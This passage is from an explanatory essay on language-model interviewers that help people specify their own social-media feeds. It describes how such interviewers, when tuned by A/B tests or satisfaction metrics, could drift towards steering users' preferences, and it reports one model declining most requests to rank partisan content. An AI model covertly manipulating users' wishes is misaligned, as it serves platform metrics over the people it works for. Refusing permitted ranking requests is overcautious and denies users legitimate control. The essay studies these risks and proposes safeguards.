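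The stricter ratings suggest that an interview can change reactions, although GATE's comparison suggests that it doesn't push everyone the same way. Some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose a service has plenty of sports highlights but few good posts about local history. Half of its users ask for highlights and like 80% of their posts, while the other half ask for local history and like 50%, so users like 65% of their posts on average. The service then tries an interviewer that mentions highlights first, and the share of users asking for them rises to 70%, which raises the average to 71%. This six-point gain is as big as the one in the Stanford study, and here it comes entirely from changing what people ask for.

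The Stanford interviewer is GPT-5 following fixed instructions that users' ratings don't alter, so nobody optimises it in this way. But its rule of suggesting only what people commonly post still steers users towards wishes the system can satisfy. There is a good reason for the rule, and an interviewer could explain it to users.

A platform would be more likely to meet the last condition, and could do so without training a model. If a company runs A/B tests on several versions of an interviewer and keeps the one with the best figures, it will select for interviewers that steer users, even if nobody intends it. The interview takes a few minutes but the feed may run for months, so even a small shift in what people ask for has a long time to improve those figures.

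If thinking hard about a feed makes people rate it more harshly, a company that judges interviews by satisfaction has another reason to steer users, by dropping the questions that make them think. Carroll and colleagues add that companies' commercial interests often conflict with users' wellbeing, so the danger isn't limited to well-meant objectives that go wrong.

This shows that a platform's interviewer could drift towards steering users' preferences. The examples are deliberately simple and can't show how often this would happen or how large the effect would be.

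### Safeguards

An interview can hardly avoid influencing preferences altogether, and avoiding it would also rule out the explanations that Saracay and colleagues recommend. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a change most people would welcome, such as disliking your first few operas and then loving the rest.

They compare eight objectives that a system could follow when preferences change, including the person's preferences at the end and those they would have had without the system. Each of the eight either permits influence that people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Their own proposal is to allow influence only if the person would be at least as well off as without the system, judged by every set of preferences they might come to have:

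EU(system | θ) ≥ EU(no system | θ) for every θ

Here EU is the expected total score. Converting Bob fails this test, because the original Bob objects. The drawback is that doing nothing is often the only option that passes.

A feed service could use a looser version by showing people their first description beside the new specification and asking whether they would have accepted the changes at the start. It could also keep the feed based on the first description available, so that people risk little by trying the interview.

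Popowski and colleagues recommend that an interviewer present its suggestions as provisional, let people compare alternatives, and let them revise their answers later. A list of three similar ideas encourages people to pick one, whereas contrasting options, such as "mostly good news" and "serious news, including the bad", make it clearer that there is a decision to make.

The service could ask again after a week, because the changes in Simon's experiments faded quickly. The poster experiment suggests another check after about three weeks, when people have lived with their choice. The service should also include some posts from outside the feed, because people who have seen only what they asked for have little reason to ask for anything else.

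Slovic describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about medicine. Doctors who explain options to a patient help form the patient's preferences, and MacLean argues that they should do this consciously but without dominating. He gives no simple rules, but thinks the conversation has to be more interactive than usual.

### Narrow and extreme feeds

Even if an interviewer doesn't influence their answers, people might ask for feeds that are bad for them or for others. Popowski and colleagues worry that, given full control, some people might shut out the news completely and become less informed citizens, while others might build a feed that never contradicts them and end up surrounded by misinformation. They did not measure how often people ask for such feeds.

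Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens to political content when a language model personalises recommendations. They used viewing histories from 97 Americans and the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at each point. They gave a language model summaries of the last ten videos and had it reorder the 30 recommendations. They focused on right-leaning histories because they had too few left-leaning ones.

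When told only to match the person's history, the models favoured videos that shared the person's political lean. The chance that such a video ranked above one with a different lean was 50% in YouTube's own order and between 59% and 71% in the models' orders. The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video, which was 48% in YouTube's order.

| Model | Told to match the viewing history | Also told to broaden viewpoints and demote such videos |
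|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |

The extra instruction made the rankings somewhat less relevant. Videos on the person's main topics ranked above other videos 54% or 55% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% without the instruction and 51% in YouTube's order. The labels are rough, however, since human reviewers agreed only 62% of the time when the labelling model marked a video as conspiratorial or extreme.

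These models matched behaviour instead of stated wishes, so the study bears on interviews only indirectly. An interview lets people rule out conspiracy theories, which a viewing history doesn't. But another of the study's experiments suggests that a feed could become one-sided by accident. When all the candidate videos were about the same topic, every model favoured those on the viewer's side without being asked to. If a specification for news about immigration mentions a few favourite commentators, the ranking model might likewise infer a side.

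Earlier research that Ghasemian and colleagues cite found that YouTube's recommender steers people with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. If so, replacing a platform's ranking with rankings that people specify themselves could remove a moderating influence.

### The case for letting people choose

An engagement ranking also narrows what people see, and they can't read its reasons or correct them, whereas they can at least see a specification. People's preferences are inconsistent, so they ask for content they think is good for them more readily than they click on it. One of the Stanford participants, for example, asked for unbiased and well-sourced news.

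Popowski and colleagues imagine people having separate feeds for news, entertainment and friends, and choosing between them according to what they want at the time. No single feed then has to provide everything, and a comedy feed without politics is harmless if the person reads the news elsewhere. The interviewer could suggest something better for the person, such as posts with less partisan hostility. This would also influence them, but openly, and they could refuse.

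If users don't decide what a recommender should optimise, someone else will. In the YouTube study, the researchers wrote the instruction to broaden viewpoints, and the viewers never saw it. Ghasemian and colleagues call such wording "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default". When they asked the models to prioritise partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, so the company that makes the ranking model may also limit what people can ask for. A platform could make the instruction to broaden viewpoints a default that people can read and switch off.

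The case for choice is weaker when a feed affects other people. On Bluesky, anyone can publish a feed, and Popowski and colleagues warn that somebody could use one to gather posts by vulnerable people and direct harassment at them. Accounts with few followers could suddenly have a hostile audience. Popowski and colleagues propose warning users that their posts are public, and adding a privacy setting that lets people read and follow an account but stops software from collecting its posts.
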